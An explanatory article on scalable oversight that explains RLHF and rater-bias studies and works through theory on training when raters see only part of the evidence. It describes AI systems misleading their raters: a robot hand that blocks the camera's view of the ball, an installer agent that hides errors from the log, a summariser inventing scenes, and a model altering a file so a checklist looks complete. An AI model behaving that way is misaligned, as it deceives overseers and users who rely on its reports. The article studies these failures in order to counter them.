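# Scalable oversight when human raters cannot directly verify model outputs

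## How preference labels train a model, and what they assume about the rater

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI models on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge unaided. It is needed because developers rely on human judgment to train models. No formula can score how helpful an answer is or how well a summary reads, so a rater, meaning a person who judges model outputs for training or evaluation, compares two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label, and developers use large numbers of these labels to shape a model's behaviour. This method assumes that the rater can tell which output is better, which is reasonable for summaries of a short text but usually not for summaries of a feature film, which the rater would have to watch first.

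### From one choice to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip with the better behaviour, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. They could also rate the two clips as equally good or say that they couldn't compare them, and the researchers discarded the pairs that raters couldn't compare. About an hour of this work was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

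Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a three-step pipeline for language models. Developers first train a language model until it can follow users' requests. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, which is a second model that takes in a request and an output and returns one number, the score. Finally, they train the first model to write outputs that score highly.

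The link between scores and labels is a short formula. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two summaries. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, and a score has no meaning apart from the scores of other outputs. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

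Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the labels. For each label, the training algorithm computes a loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the example, a label for A produces a loss of 0.31 and a label for B a loss of 1.31. The algorithm then shifts the scores to reduce the loss, and a label for B, the less likely choice, shifts them almost three times as much as a label for A. If raters pick A in 73 out of 100 comparisons, the gap between the scores settles near 1. The loss doesn't depend on why a rater chose A, so a label from someone who checked every sentence has the same effect as one from someone who liked the opening line.

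The last step raises the score of what the model writes, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The quantity that training pushes up is

r(y) − β · ln(p_new(y) / p_start(y))

Here y is an output, p_start(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, p_new(y) is its probability under the model in training, and β controls how strongly drift from the starting model is penalized. If β is 0.1 and training has made a summary twenty times as likely, the penalty is about 0.3, because ln 20 is about 3. This reduces a score of 2.0 to about 1.7, so a summary that scores 1.8 and has become no more likely would count for more. Developers include the penalty because raters compared only a certain kind of output, and the reward model's scores for very different text can be far off.

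RLHF was the centre of attention when ChatGPT appeared. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert treats it as one part of a longer process that also includes training on human or machine-written examples and on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as much of mathematics and coding. No program can check a film summary in this way, so a person, or a model in their place, still has to judge which summary is better. According to Lambert, how much the newest models rely on human labels versus labels from other models is not public.

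The procedure also relies on judging being easier than doing. According to Lambert, one of the main reasons preference data works so well is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, who ran oversight experiments at OpenAI, calls this a common theme of scalable oversight research. Leike describes the rater's job as choosing between two answers when nobody has the true label, and expects that simply paying people for such choices will stop working as the tasks get harder. For film summaries, this advantage already mostly disappears because a rater who wants to check a summary has to watch the same film as its writer, not because the task is difficult.

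A preference label also carries limited information. Lambert points out that the chosen output is often only better than the other one, and both may be wrong. Some developers let raters mark the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-step scale, but they commonly reduce the answer to A or B before fitting the reward model.

To allow for bad labels, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to 0.05 + 0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)). With a score gap of 1, the predicted probability drops from 73% to 71%, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the gap. This assumption suits accidental errors, such as pressing the wrong key, which favour either side equally often and so average out over enough labels. It doesn't suit a rater who could not see the evidence and chose by some other feature of the text, because such choices may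 all be biased in the same direction.

### When the rater can read the source

OpenAI's 2020 study *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* shows RLHF under favourable conditions. Raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries were a few dozen words at most, and a rater could read them and the post in a couple of minutes. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposes ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would overlook. They then read the post, chose the better summary and marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons this way.

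Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often people give the same label. They don't measure how often the labels were right. Some of the disagreement is presumably taste, since two decent summaries of a post about a family quarrel may differ only in emphasis. Still, people disagreed on roughly one comparison in four, even though everyone could read the full text.

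The labels were good enough to train on. People preferred the resulting summaries to the ones Reddit users had written themselves and to those of much larger models trained only to imitate human summaries. The trained models also worked on news articles without further training on news. The models are long out of date, but the labelling set-up remains a useful benchmark for careful comparison when the source is short.

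### The same comparison for a 90-minute film

If the source were a 90-minute film and everything else stayed the same, reading two 200-word summaries would take about two minutes, but checking them would take at least 90 minutes, and longer if the rater stopped and rewound. At one film per comparison, 65,000 comparisons would require about 97,500 hours of viewing, or nearly fifty years of full-time work. A developer could reduce this by having each rater judge many pairs about the same film, but the comparisons would then cover fewer films and rely more on the rater's memory.

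Existing video datasets give some idea of how much time and money annotation takes, though they consist of questions, answers and marked highlights rather than preference labels. *Video Understanding* (2026) cites one dataset of about 5,000 videos that took 100 undergraduates a year, and another of 10,000 videos that took three months and cost roughly $16,000. The videos in both are far shorter than a film.

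Video is also harder to check than a text that takes equally long to read. A rater can't search moving images by word the way a reader can search a document for a name, jump to the right page and skim the rest. Suppose one summary says the heroine burns a letter, the other says she hides it in a piano, and no character mentions the letter aloud. The rater then has to look through the film for the scene. To confirm a claim that she never opens the letter, the rater has to watch the whole film.

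A transcript helps a good deal by making speech searchable, but it leaves out whatever appears only on screen. Automatic transcripts also introduce errors. *Video Understanding* notes that the YouTube transcripts some researchers have used as cheap labels contain faulty grammar and drift out of sync with the video.

*LVSum* (Patel, Ozyildirim and colleagues, 2026) partly measures how much a transcript omits. The study used 72 online videos of 10 to 55 minutes. Up to ten annotators watched each video in full, then watched it again to mark the important moments. The researchers gave AI models the transcript, a set of still frames, or both, and compared the models' ranking of moments with the annotators' using Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, reached 0.062 with frames alone, 0.089 with the transcript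 alone and 0.101 with both. So most of the useful information was in the words, but the pictures added information that the words lacked, such as on-screen text, demonstrations and visible emotion. However, Qwen3-VL, an open model, did worse with both than with the transcript alone.

These results probably understate what a viewer gets from the picture, because each model received only 96 frames per video, about one every ten seconds for a video of average length. In a 90-minute film, 96 frames would be one every 56 seconds, and a model could easily miss a letter being burned.

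The LVSum examples also show that a summary can fail separately on faithfulness (whether the source supports everything in the summary) and coverage (whether the summary includes what matters in the source). For an episode of the cartoon *Courage the Cowardly Dog*, Qwen3-VL's summary opens with Courage expressing a dislike of spring cleaning and then discovering a record. In the episode, a different character does these things. The summary picks sensible events and reads well, but it is unfaithful. Another source is a long piece of atmospheric music with a nearly static picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary describes the logo and the golden symbol on the screen but leaves out the build-up of the drums, the slowing down and the fade-out, which are nearly all that happens.

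Someone who reads only the summaries can detect neither unfaithful statements nor omissions. To check faithfulness, a rater takes a sentence from the summary and looks for support in the source. To find an omission, the rater needs some knowledge of the whole source, because no sentence in the summary points to what is missing. Judging coverage also requires deciding what matters, and people disagree about that even when they have all watched the same video. The annotators' rankings agreed with one another at a τ of only 0.134. This measure is strict because it compares the importance of individual seconds, but a developer who asks for labels on coverage should still expect some honest disagreement.

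### Why a rater may be unable to verify an output

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" with the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its designers want to reward the robot according to how pleased the user would be after spending "a few hours looking at the result in detail". Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the designers use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. The problem was to use a few careful inspections and many quick ones to train the behaviour that careful inspection would reward. One proposal was to show the robot its true reward only occasionally and have it learn which quick signals predict that reward, and when.

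Later definitions put more weight on the model's abilities. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ask for supervision that stays reliable once models reach and pass the general level of human performance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) likewise concerns tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. The film summary fits the earlier definition, because writing it takes no superhuman ability and anyone with time to watch the film could judge it.

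Lack of time or access is one reason a rater cannot verify an output. Bowman and colleagues deliberately limited time by giving people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Four participants working without help averaged 49% correct. The researchers excluded the results of a fifth, who got 89% correct.

A rater may instead lack expertise. In the same study, other participants answered questions from specialised school, university and professional exams, and four of them averaged 57% unaided. More time would not have given them the knowledge they lacked. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, but considers the problem fundamental when people judge badly even with full information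 and plenty of time.

The system itself can also hide evidence from the rater. The cleaning robot might push a mess under the rug, and the user, who has time to look and knows how to recognise dirt, sees a clean floor. Bowman and colleagues raise the same concern about models that intentionally mislead their supervisors. More time may not help the rater much if the system controls what the rater sees.

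Published accounts do not always distinguish these cases. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the oversight problem to the cost of frequent human evaluation and to the complexity of what people have to evaluate, and it lists book summaries under complexity, alongside computer code and weather forecasts. That placement seems slightly wrong. A novel may be subtle, but its summary is hard to judge mostly because the rater has not read the novel, whereas rereading a weather forecast does not give a rater the knowledge of meteorology needed to judge it.

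The main subject here is raters' lack of time or access, and the other two reasons they can't verify outputs are discussed where they complicate it. When time or access is the problem, researchers can still pay for correct labels. A researcher who doubts a cheap labelling method can pay a few people to watch a few films from beginning to end, then count how often the cheap labels were wrong.

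## What raters go by when they cannot check

A rater who must choose between two summaries of a film they haven't watched can go only by how smoothly each one reads, how detailed and long it is, how confident it sounds, and whether the story is plausible. These features can help, since a garbled summary may well come from a model that lost track of the plot. But a model can write a fluent, confident sentence about a scene that doesn't exist as easily as about one that does.

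Detail is especially misleading when raters compare two outputs. Suppose one summary of a film, B, describes a scene that another, A, doesn't mention. A rater who hasn't seen the film can't tell whether B invented the scene or A left it out, and B looks more complete either way.

### Errors in a confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested what overall quality scores capture and whether tone affects which errors raters notice. They began with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, each written by a person or one of four language models. One group of paid online raters scored each output from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each output for ten kinds of error. These included factual errors, which are false statements about the world, and inconsistencies, which misrepresent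 material in the request. The request for a news summary contains the article, so an inconsistency in the summary is a failure of faithfulness.

The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. A developer who trains on overall scores therefore gets only a weak signal about faithfulness, even when the rater can see the whole article.

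The raters were attentive. When the researchers tested them by sometimes including an output written for a different request, they scored it lower more than 97% of the time. However, they also marked these misplaced outputs as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, although an answer to the wrong question is no more likely to be false. They seem to have let an overall impression guide their answers about particular errors. The instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by the pay rates, they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of outputs.

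In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to vary the style of five models' answers. One instruction told the models to answer assertively, as if very knowledgeable, and another to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. A third asked for simple words, and a fourth for complex, technical language. This produced 1,500 outputs, and another group of raters confirmed that the styles differed as intended. Because an instruction might also change how many errors a model makes, the researchers checked about 300 outputs themselves. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

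| Instruction to the model | Factual errors marked by raters | Factual errors marked by researchers | Inconsistencies marked by raters | Inconsistencies marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

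The researchers found about half as many factual errors in cautious outputs as in assertive ones, but raters marked more in the cautious outputs. Raters marked one error for every eleven the researchers marked in assertive outputs, compared with more than one for every two in cautious outputs. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors raters reported.

Raters also overlooked repetition in assertive outputs, marking it in 1.2% of them, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. People can notice repetition without checking a source, so a confident tone may make them read less critically, as well as substituting for missing evidence.

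The researchers' own figures are less certain than the raters'. They come from roughly 60 outputs per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three outputs and could be due to chance. The drop in the raters' figure from 7.1% to 2.2% is based on several times as many outputs. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis.

Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, though better outputs may simply sound more assertive. If the tone itself raises scores, training will reward it, and raters do make more errors on outputs from models trained with RLHF, as the next section explains. Asking raters to look for specific errors before giving an overall score may be a partial remedy, because their scores then reflected those errors more closely. A later section covers judging an output claim by claim, which takes this further.

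### Later evidence on tone, length and citations

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found a similar effect of tone with images. They showed 800 people a picture, a short scenario and a model's explanation of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers planted errors in some explanations and reworded them to sound hedged, neutral or confident. The share of people who reported an error was 50.4% with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral and 40.5% with confident. These shares appear to include people who saw a flawless explanation, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. People's stated trust hardly changed with the tone, so asking raters how much they trusted the model would not have revealed the effect.

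The type of error mattered more than the tone. People reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and only 39% of those with an omission, compared with 15.5% of flawless ones. Everyone could see the picture, and without it they would presumably have caught far fewer invented details.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each. For about 4,000 of them, the answer came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage, that was unrelated to whether it was correct. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Correct and wrong answers had the same two averages, so the arbitrary signs affected ratings as much as actual correctness did, though both effects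 were small. Anyone could have checked one of the questions with school physics. It asked how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, and the wrong answer multiplied the two numbers instead of dividing. Once the researchers revealed the right answers, correctness had by far the largest effect on people's trust.

Length has a similar influence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

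Citations look like evidence even to someone who never opens them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from visitors to a public website who compared answers by models that search the web. It added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that a positive coefficient means a feature is associated with winning. Longer answers (0.33) and answers with more citations (0.21) did better. In a sample of 800 conversations, irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.27) as citations that supported the claim (0.29). These are correlations, and the irrelevant citations may have accompanied something else that people liked.

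Trained researchers with access to the cited papers did better. *SciArena* (2025) collected votes on answers to scientific questions from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. Supporting citations counted in an answer's favour (coefficient 0.155), and irrelevant or contradicting ones counted against it (−0.154). Length still helped, but less than half as much as on the public site. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons with more controls and found no significant effect of length. The raters preferred answers with fewer citations from more varied sources. Length did have a large effect in a second set of expert comparisons, but that set had only 169. The experts differed from the public in knowledge, training and the questions they judged, so these results can't show how much access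 to the sources helped.

Blind people who use AI descriptions of images are in much the same position as raters who cannot check an output against its source. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, cite earlier work in which blind and low-vision users found fluent but wrong descriptions more plausible than sighted evaluators did. In their own study, 15 such users saw where nine descriptions from three models agreed and disagreed. They identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as they did with a single description. Comparing descriptions helps users without access to the source see which claims to doubt, but not which version is right, and it won't reveal a mistake that all the models make.

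### A worked example: watching a tenth of the film

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how these habits produce wrong labels. Summary A of a 90-minute film is faithful, while Summary B is livelier because it contains an invented scene. The rater has only a partial view of the film because they watch a random tenth of it, or nine minutes.

The rater has a 10% chance of seeing the part where the invented scene is supposed to happen. A rater who sees that part notices the invention 90% of the time, so the chance of catching it is 0.10 × 0.90 = 9%. Raters who catch it still prefer B 5% of the time. Raters who don't catch it prefer B 70% of the time, because it reads better. The share of labels for B is then

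0.91 × 0.70 + 0.09 × 0.05 ≈ 0.64

So 64% of the labels favour the unfaithful summary, and a developer would get better labels by tossing a coin.

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to ask several raters and take the majority. This averages out random mistakes, but it can't remove an error that most of the raters share. If each rater independently has a 64% chance of choosing B, the wrong answer, the majority of five raters will choose B about 75% of the time. With 25 raters this rises to about 93%, and with 101 to more than 99%. If each rater instead had a 64% chance of being right, adding raters would make the label more accurate by the same amount.

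Voting also loses information that individual raters find. There is about a 38% chance that at least one of the five catches the fabrication, but that rater's label counts no more than the label of someone who saw nothing relevant. The developer would learn more by asking whether any rater had found a false statement.

Raters choose B less often when they watch more of the film. If they watch a share f of it, B's share of the labels is 0.70 − 0.585f, which falls below one half once they watch more than about 34% of the film, or 31 minutes. Bringing B's share below one half would take 20% of the film if uninformed raters preferred B 60% of the time, and 52% if they preferred it 90% of the time. In the original example, even raters who watched the whole film would choose B about 12% of the time, because they would sometimes miss the error or prefer B anyway.

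### Agreement between raters and accuracy

Developers often check the quality of labels by measuring inter-rater agreement because it doesn't require correct answers. But two pairs of raters can agree equally often even if one pair is much more accurate. In the example, two raters who watch none of the film agree 58% of the time, and so do two who each watch about 68% of it. Only 30% of the first pair's labels are right, compared with 70% of the second pair's. If B's style appealed to 90% of uninformed raters, two of them would agree 82% of the time, and 90% of their labels would be wrong. That is more agreement than OpenAI's researchers reached when they compared summaries of Reddit posts they had read in full.

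Shared error also occurs in practice. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. When participants saw a model's answer without an explanation or sources, they agreed with it 67.2% of the time if it was right and 78.2% of the time if it was wrong. They were also more confident about the wrong answers and spent less time on them. The researchers attribute this pattern to their choice of questions, so the figures aren't general rates. When the model was wrong on questions like these, recruiting more participants would mostly have made the majority more likely to agree with it.

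Developers also can't assume that raters will notice when a label doesn't match their judgment. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their recorded preference for the opposite one. Reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change on standard evaluation metrics.

### Study designs that hide missing evidence

Raters with a partial view can give clear answers if they are asked something they can answer without the source. In *Semantic Video Trailers*, Oosterhuis, Ravi and Bendersky (2016) made 20-second trailers from YouTube videos more than ten minutes long, choosing the moments that best matched a search query. They found that most people struggled to judge a single trailer, so they showed raters the query and two trailers side by side. Without seeing the full video, raters chose the better trailer to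 show someone looking for a video on that subject. They preferred the trailer made by the researchers' main method to the video's first 20 seconds in 73% of comparisons, but to a trailer sampled evenly from the whole video in only 56%.

These labels are reasonable for choosing a preview, but they don't show whether a trailer represents the video, because raters could just as easily prefer a misleading one. The researchers discarded judgments made in under 30 seconds to exclude people who weren't trying, but watching two trailers one after the other takes 40 seconds, so some of the remaining raters may not have watched both in full.

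In a smaller follow-up with 60 judgments, raters did score coverage. They saw a single trailer and rated how well it captured "all relevant parts of the video". The main method's trailers averaged 4.47 out of 5 and the evenly sampled ones 4.38. Going by the study's description, raters could not have known what the trailer left out. Yet coverage received the highest scores in the questionnaire, well above visual quality (3.94 and 3.54), which raters could judge directly.

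Researchers can also hide missing evidence by dropping the comparisons that raters find hard. In *UVE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for testing whether AI models can judge AI-generated video. They compared pairs of clips on 15 aspects, such as natural motion and lighting, and kept only the pairs they could judge with confidence, which left 4,042 labels. When three other annotators relabelled a sample, agreement reached 0.803 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

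The procedure makes sense for a benchmark, which needs clear answers. The clips also last only about five seconds, so everyone could watch them in full. But the 0.803 applies only to the pairs that were kept. Suppose raters agree 95% of the time on 40 easy pairs and 55% of the time on 60 hard ones. Their overall agreement is 71%. Discarding the hard pairs raises it to 95%, even though the raters' judgment hasn't improved.

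Discarding unsure answers could make the labels for film summaries worse. A rater who hasn't seen the relevant scene is right to be unsure, while a confident rater may have been persuaded by B's style. Dropping the unsure label and keeping the confident one increases the share of labels based on style. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends giving raters an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, not penalizing them for using it, and tracking how often they do. A developer could then see which comparisons need someone to watch more of the film. The option helps only if raters recognize when they lack evidence, and the high coverage scores in the trailer study suggest that they often don't.

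## What training does with labels given on a partial view

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball, with raters judging its attempts on video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. That worked because someone noticed the trick and the missing evidence was easy to supply. Supplying the missing evidence is harder when a rater hasn't watched a film, because they would need to see most of it.

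The robot began by moving at random, so some early clips probably showed the hand in front of the ball by accident. Raters approved of these clips, the reward model learned to score them highly, and training made the movement more frequent. This required no plan to fool anyone. One mistaken label would have done little harm, but training pushes a model towards whatever scores best, including in situations where raters are reliably wrong.

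*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects similar cases in which programs stand in for human raters. In one, the simulated rater couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model altered a file without the simulated rater's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete.

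The penalty for drifting from the starting model does not prevent this, and a modest bias in the labels can become a large one in the model. In the earlier example, 64% of the labels favoured a film summary with an invented scene. A reward model that fits those labels gives the invention a lead of about 0.575. Under the training objective described earlier, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the invention by e^(lead/β), which is about 315 when β is 0.1. If the starting model invented a scene in 5% of its summaries, the fully trained model would do so in about 94%. Even if only 52% of the labels favoured the invention, its share would roughly double, to 10.5%. The calculation assumes that the summaries are otherwise alike and that training reaches the optimum, which real training does not do.

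### How good an episode looks to the rater

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF aims for when the model sees everything and the rater sees only part of it. Let s stand for everything that happened in one episode, such as an agent's attempt at a task. Its return, G(s), is what the episode is worth by the rater's own values, if the rater knew all of it. The rater gets only the observations O(s), for instance a log file, and forms a belief B about what lies behind them. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the rater gives to the possibility that s′ is what happened. The episode then looks as good as the average return under that belief:

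G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over every possible s′

When the rater compares two episodes, the Bradley–Terry formula applies to G_obs rather than to G. A standard reward model is fitted as though the rater had seen everything, so it learns G_obs. J is the average of G over the episodes a model produces, and J_obs is the average of G_obs over the same episodes. Training therefore produces a high J_obs, although the developer wants a high J.

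The gap between the two can go either way. If an episode looks better than it is, the difference G_obs(s) − G(s) is its overestimation error. If it looks worse than it is, the difference G(s) − G_obs(s) is its underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, both relative to the behaviour that would truly be best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the model's behaviour increases the average overestimation error and also looks better to the rater (J_obs is higher).
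- **Overjustification:** the model's behaviour reduces the average underestimation error but is really worse (J is lower).

Overjustification is the less obvious failure because it makes the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on the report, the advisor knows more about the work, but they have no time left to plan.

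Their main theorem compares the behaviour that is truly best with the behaviour that looks best. If neither is best by the other's standard, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the definitions, because

J_obs = J + average overestimation − average underestimation

Training selects behaviour with a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best behaviour. This requires a rise in overestimation or a fall in underestimation. A rise in overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because J_obs is also higher, and a fall in underestimation counts as overjustification because J is also lower.

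Here, "deceptive" describes behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs and gains from them, regardless of intent. The robot hand's behaviour fits this definition. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on this theory for AI agents, whose raters may lack the time and capacity to review everything an agent did.

### The software installer in numbers

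Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software while the rater reads only the log. The agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. A working CUDA installation adds 10 points, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also turn off error messages during the CUDA installation, so that a failure does not appear in the log. The rater dislikes a hidden failure more than a visible one, and the paper's experiments subtract one extra point for hiding a failure.

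Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there (a return of 1) or hid a failure (a return of −5). A rater who considers both equally likely values this log at −2. An openly logged failure has a return of −4, so hiding the failure raises the rater's estimate by two points but lowers the actual return by one.

The table gives the average return of each behaviour and how it looks to raters who assign a 50% or 90% probability to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver.

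| After installing the driver, the agent | True average return | As it looks at 50% suspicion | As it looks at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

With labels from the 50% rater, training selects the agent that hides errors. This agent looks 1.5 points better than it is, an effect called deceptive inflation. Training stops favouring it only when the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6 (about 83%). When the researchers ran the training with a simulated rater and varied the suspicion and the penalty, the agent's behaviour switched at exactly the values given by the formula.

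More suspicion doesn't always help, though. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the driver, which returns 1, because trying CUDA returns −2.5 on average. But a rater with 90% suspicion values stopping at −4.4, since the short log looks as if the agent hid a failed installation. Training therefore selects an agent that tries CUDA anyway and logs any failure to show that it hid nothing, which is called overjustification. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes standard RLHF choose the right behaviour, because trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better than stopping. It produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

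A second example involves NumPy, a Python package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The installation has a 50% chance of success, and the agent can turn on detailed messages, which the rater finds tedious. If a rater who sees no message thinks the package is more than 30% likely to be installed, training produces an agent that never attempts the installation. If the rater's estimate is lower, training produces an agent that turns on the detailed messages. No estimate leads to the quiet installation that the rater wants.

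### The same incentives for a film summariser

A model that summarises films has the whole film, while its rater has only the summary and perhaps a few minutes of footage. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model can't make out a key scene. A summary that admits the gap is worth 6 points. A summary that fills the gap with an invented scene is worth 2, but the same text would be worth 9 if the scene were real. A rater who thinks the scene is 80% likely to be real will value the invented version at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points. The rater will prefer the invented version to the honest one whenever they think the scene is more than about 57% likely to be real.

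Now suppose the film does contain the scene, and the rater is warier, with a trust of 50%. A plain, accurate summary is worth 9 but looks worth only 5.5. Another summary interrupts the story with timecodes and quoted dialogue to prove that the scene exists, which makes it tedious and lowers its value to 7. Because the rater can confirm it, it also looks worth 7, so training reinforces it over the better summary. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the evidence outside the summary, where it doesn't interrupt the story.

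If raters always watch the first ten minutes, they penalize mistakes about the opening but miss those about the ending. The model would then have a reason to be accurate about the opening and only plausible about the rest. Showing each rater a different part would spread the incentive for accuracy over the whole film, although a random tenth is too little to make the labels right, as the earlier calculation showed.

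### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires deterministic observations, meaning that the same episode always produces the same evidence. A fixed ten-minute extract meets this requirement. If the extract is chosen at random, the exact result no longer applies, but the incentive to look good remains.

The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that reaches the optimum. Real developers have a limited number of labels and penalize drift, so the theorem describes which direction training pushes the model, but not how far. Direct preference optimization, which trains on preference labels without a separate reward model, pushes the model in the same direction.

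Raters in the theory choose according to the average return under their beliefs, with some random error. Lang and colleagues consider this model of raters unrealistic but generous, and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as those in the theory. The evidence in the previous section supports this expectation, since raters missed errors in confident answers even when they could look up the facts.

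The rater's belief can be anything, but it doesn't adapt to the model being trained. If the rater knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. No rater can do that for a film summariser. Telling raters how often the model has been inventing scenes might still help keep them from trusting it far too much.

The analysis leaves out models that tell the rater about the results of their own work, such as an asset manager that reports gains it hasn't made. This simplification matters especially for summaries, because a film summary is a report about something the rater hasn't seen. The examples above handle this by treating the text as part of what happened, but the rater then has to consider every film the model could have been summarizing.

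The theory also doesn't cover what happens after the rater gives the label. *RLHS* (2025) studies this later stage, when a person acts on the model's answer and experiences the consequences. Someone who chose a film because of its summary will find out about the invented scene, but by then the label is already in the training data.

### If the developer knows what the rater believes

Part of the problem is that the reward model treats every label as a judgment of what actually happened. If the developer knew the rater's beliefs, they could instead treat the label as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. Disapproval of the short installation log would then count against both "stopped" and "hid a failure", weighted by how likely the rater thought each was.

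Lang and colleagues tried modelling the rater's beliefs in the two installation examples, with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. They report four settings in which standard RLHF selected the wrong behaviour. This method led to the right behaviour in three of them, though they attribute one of the three to luck.

The failure comes from an ambiguity that more data can't remove. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the rater considers both cases equally likely, the labels determine only their average value, which is 10. A reward model that gives 10 to each case fits the labels, but so does one that gives 0 to the success with error messages on and 20 to the success with them off. A model trained on the second set of scores would hide its errors. In general, the labels determine the return up to a constant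 and up to any change that rewards for individual states could produce and that averages to zero under the rater's belief for every observation. In the NumPy example no such change exists, so the labels and the belief together determine the return up to a constant. In cases like that, small mistakes about the rater's belief cause only small mistakes in the inferred return.

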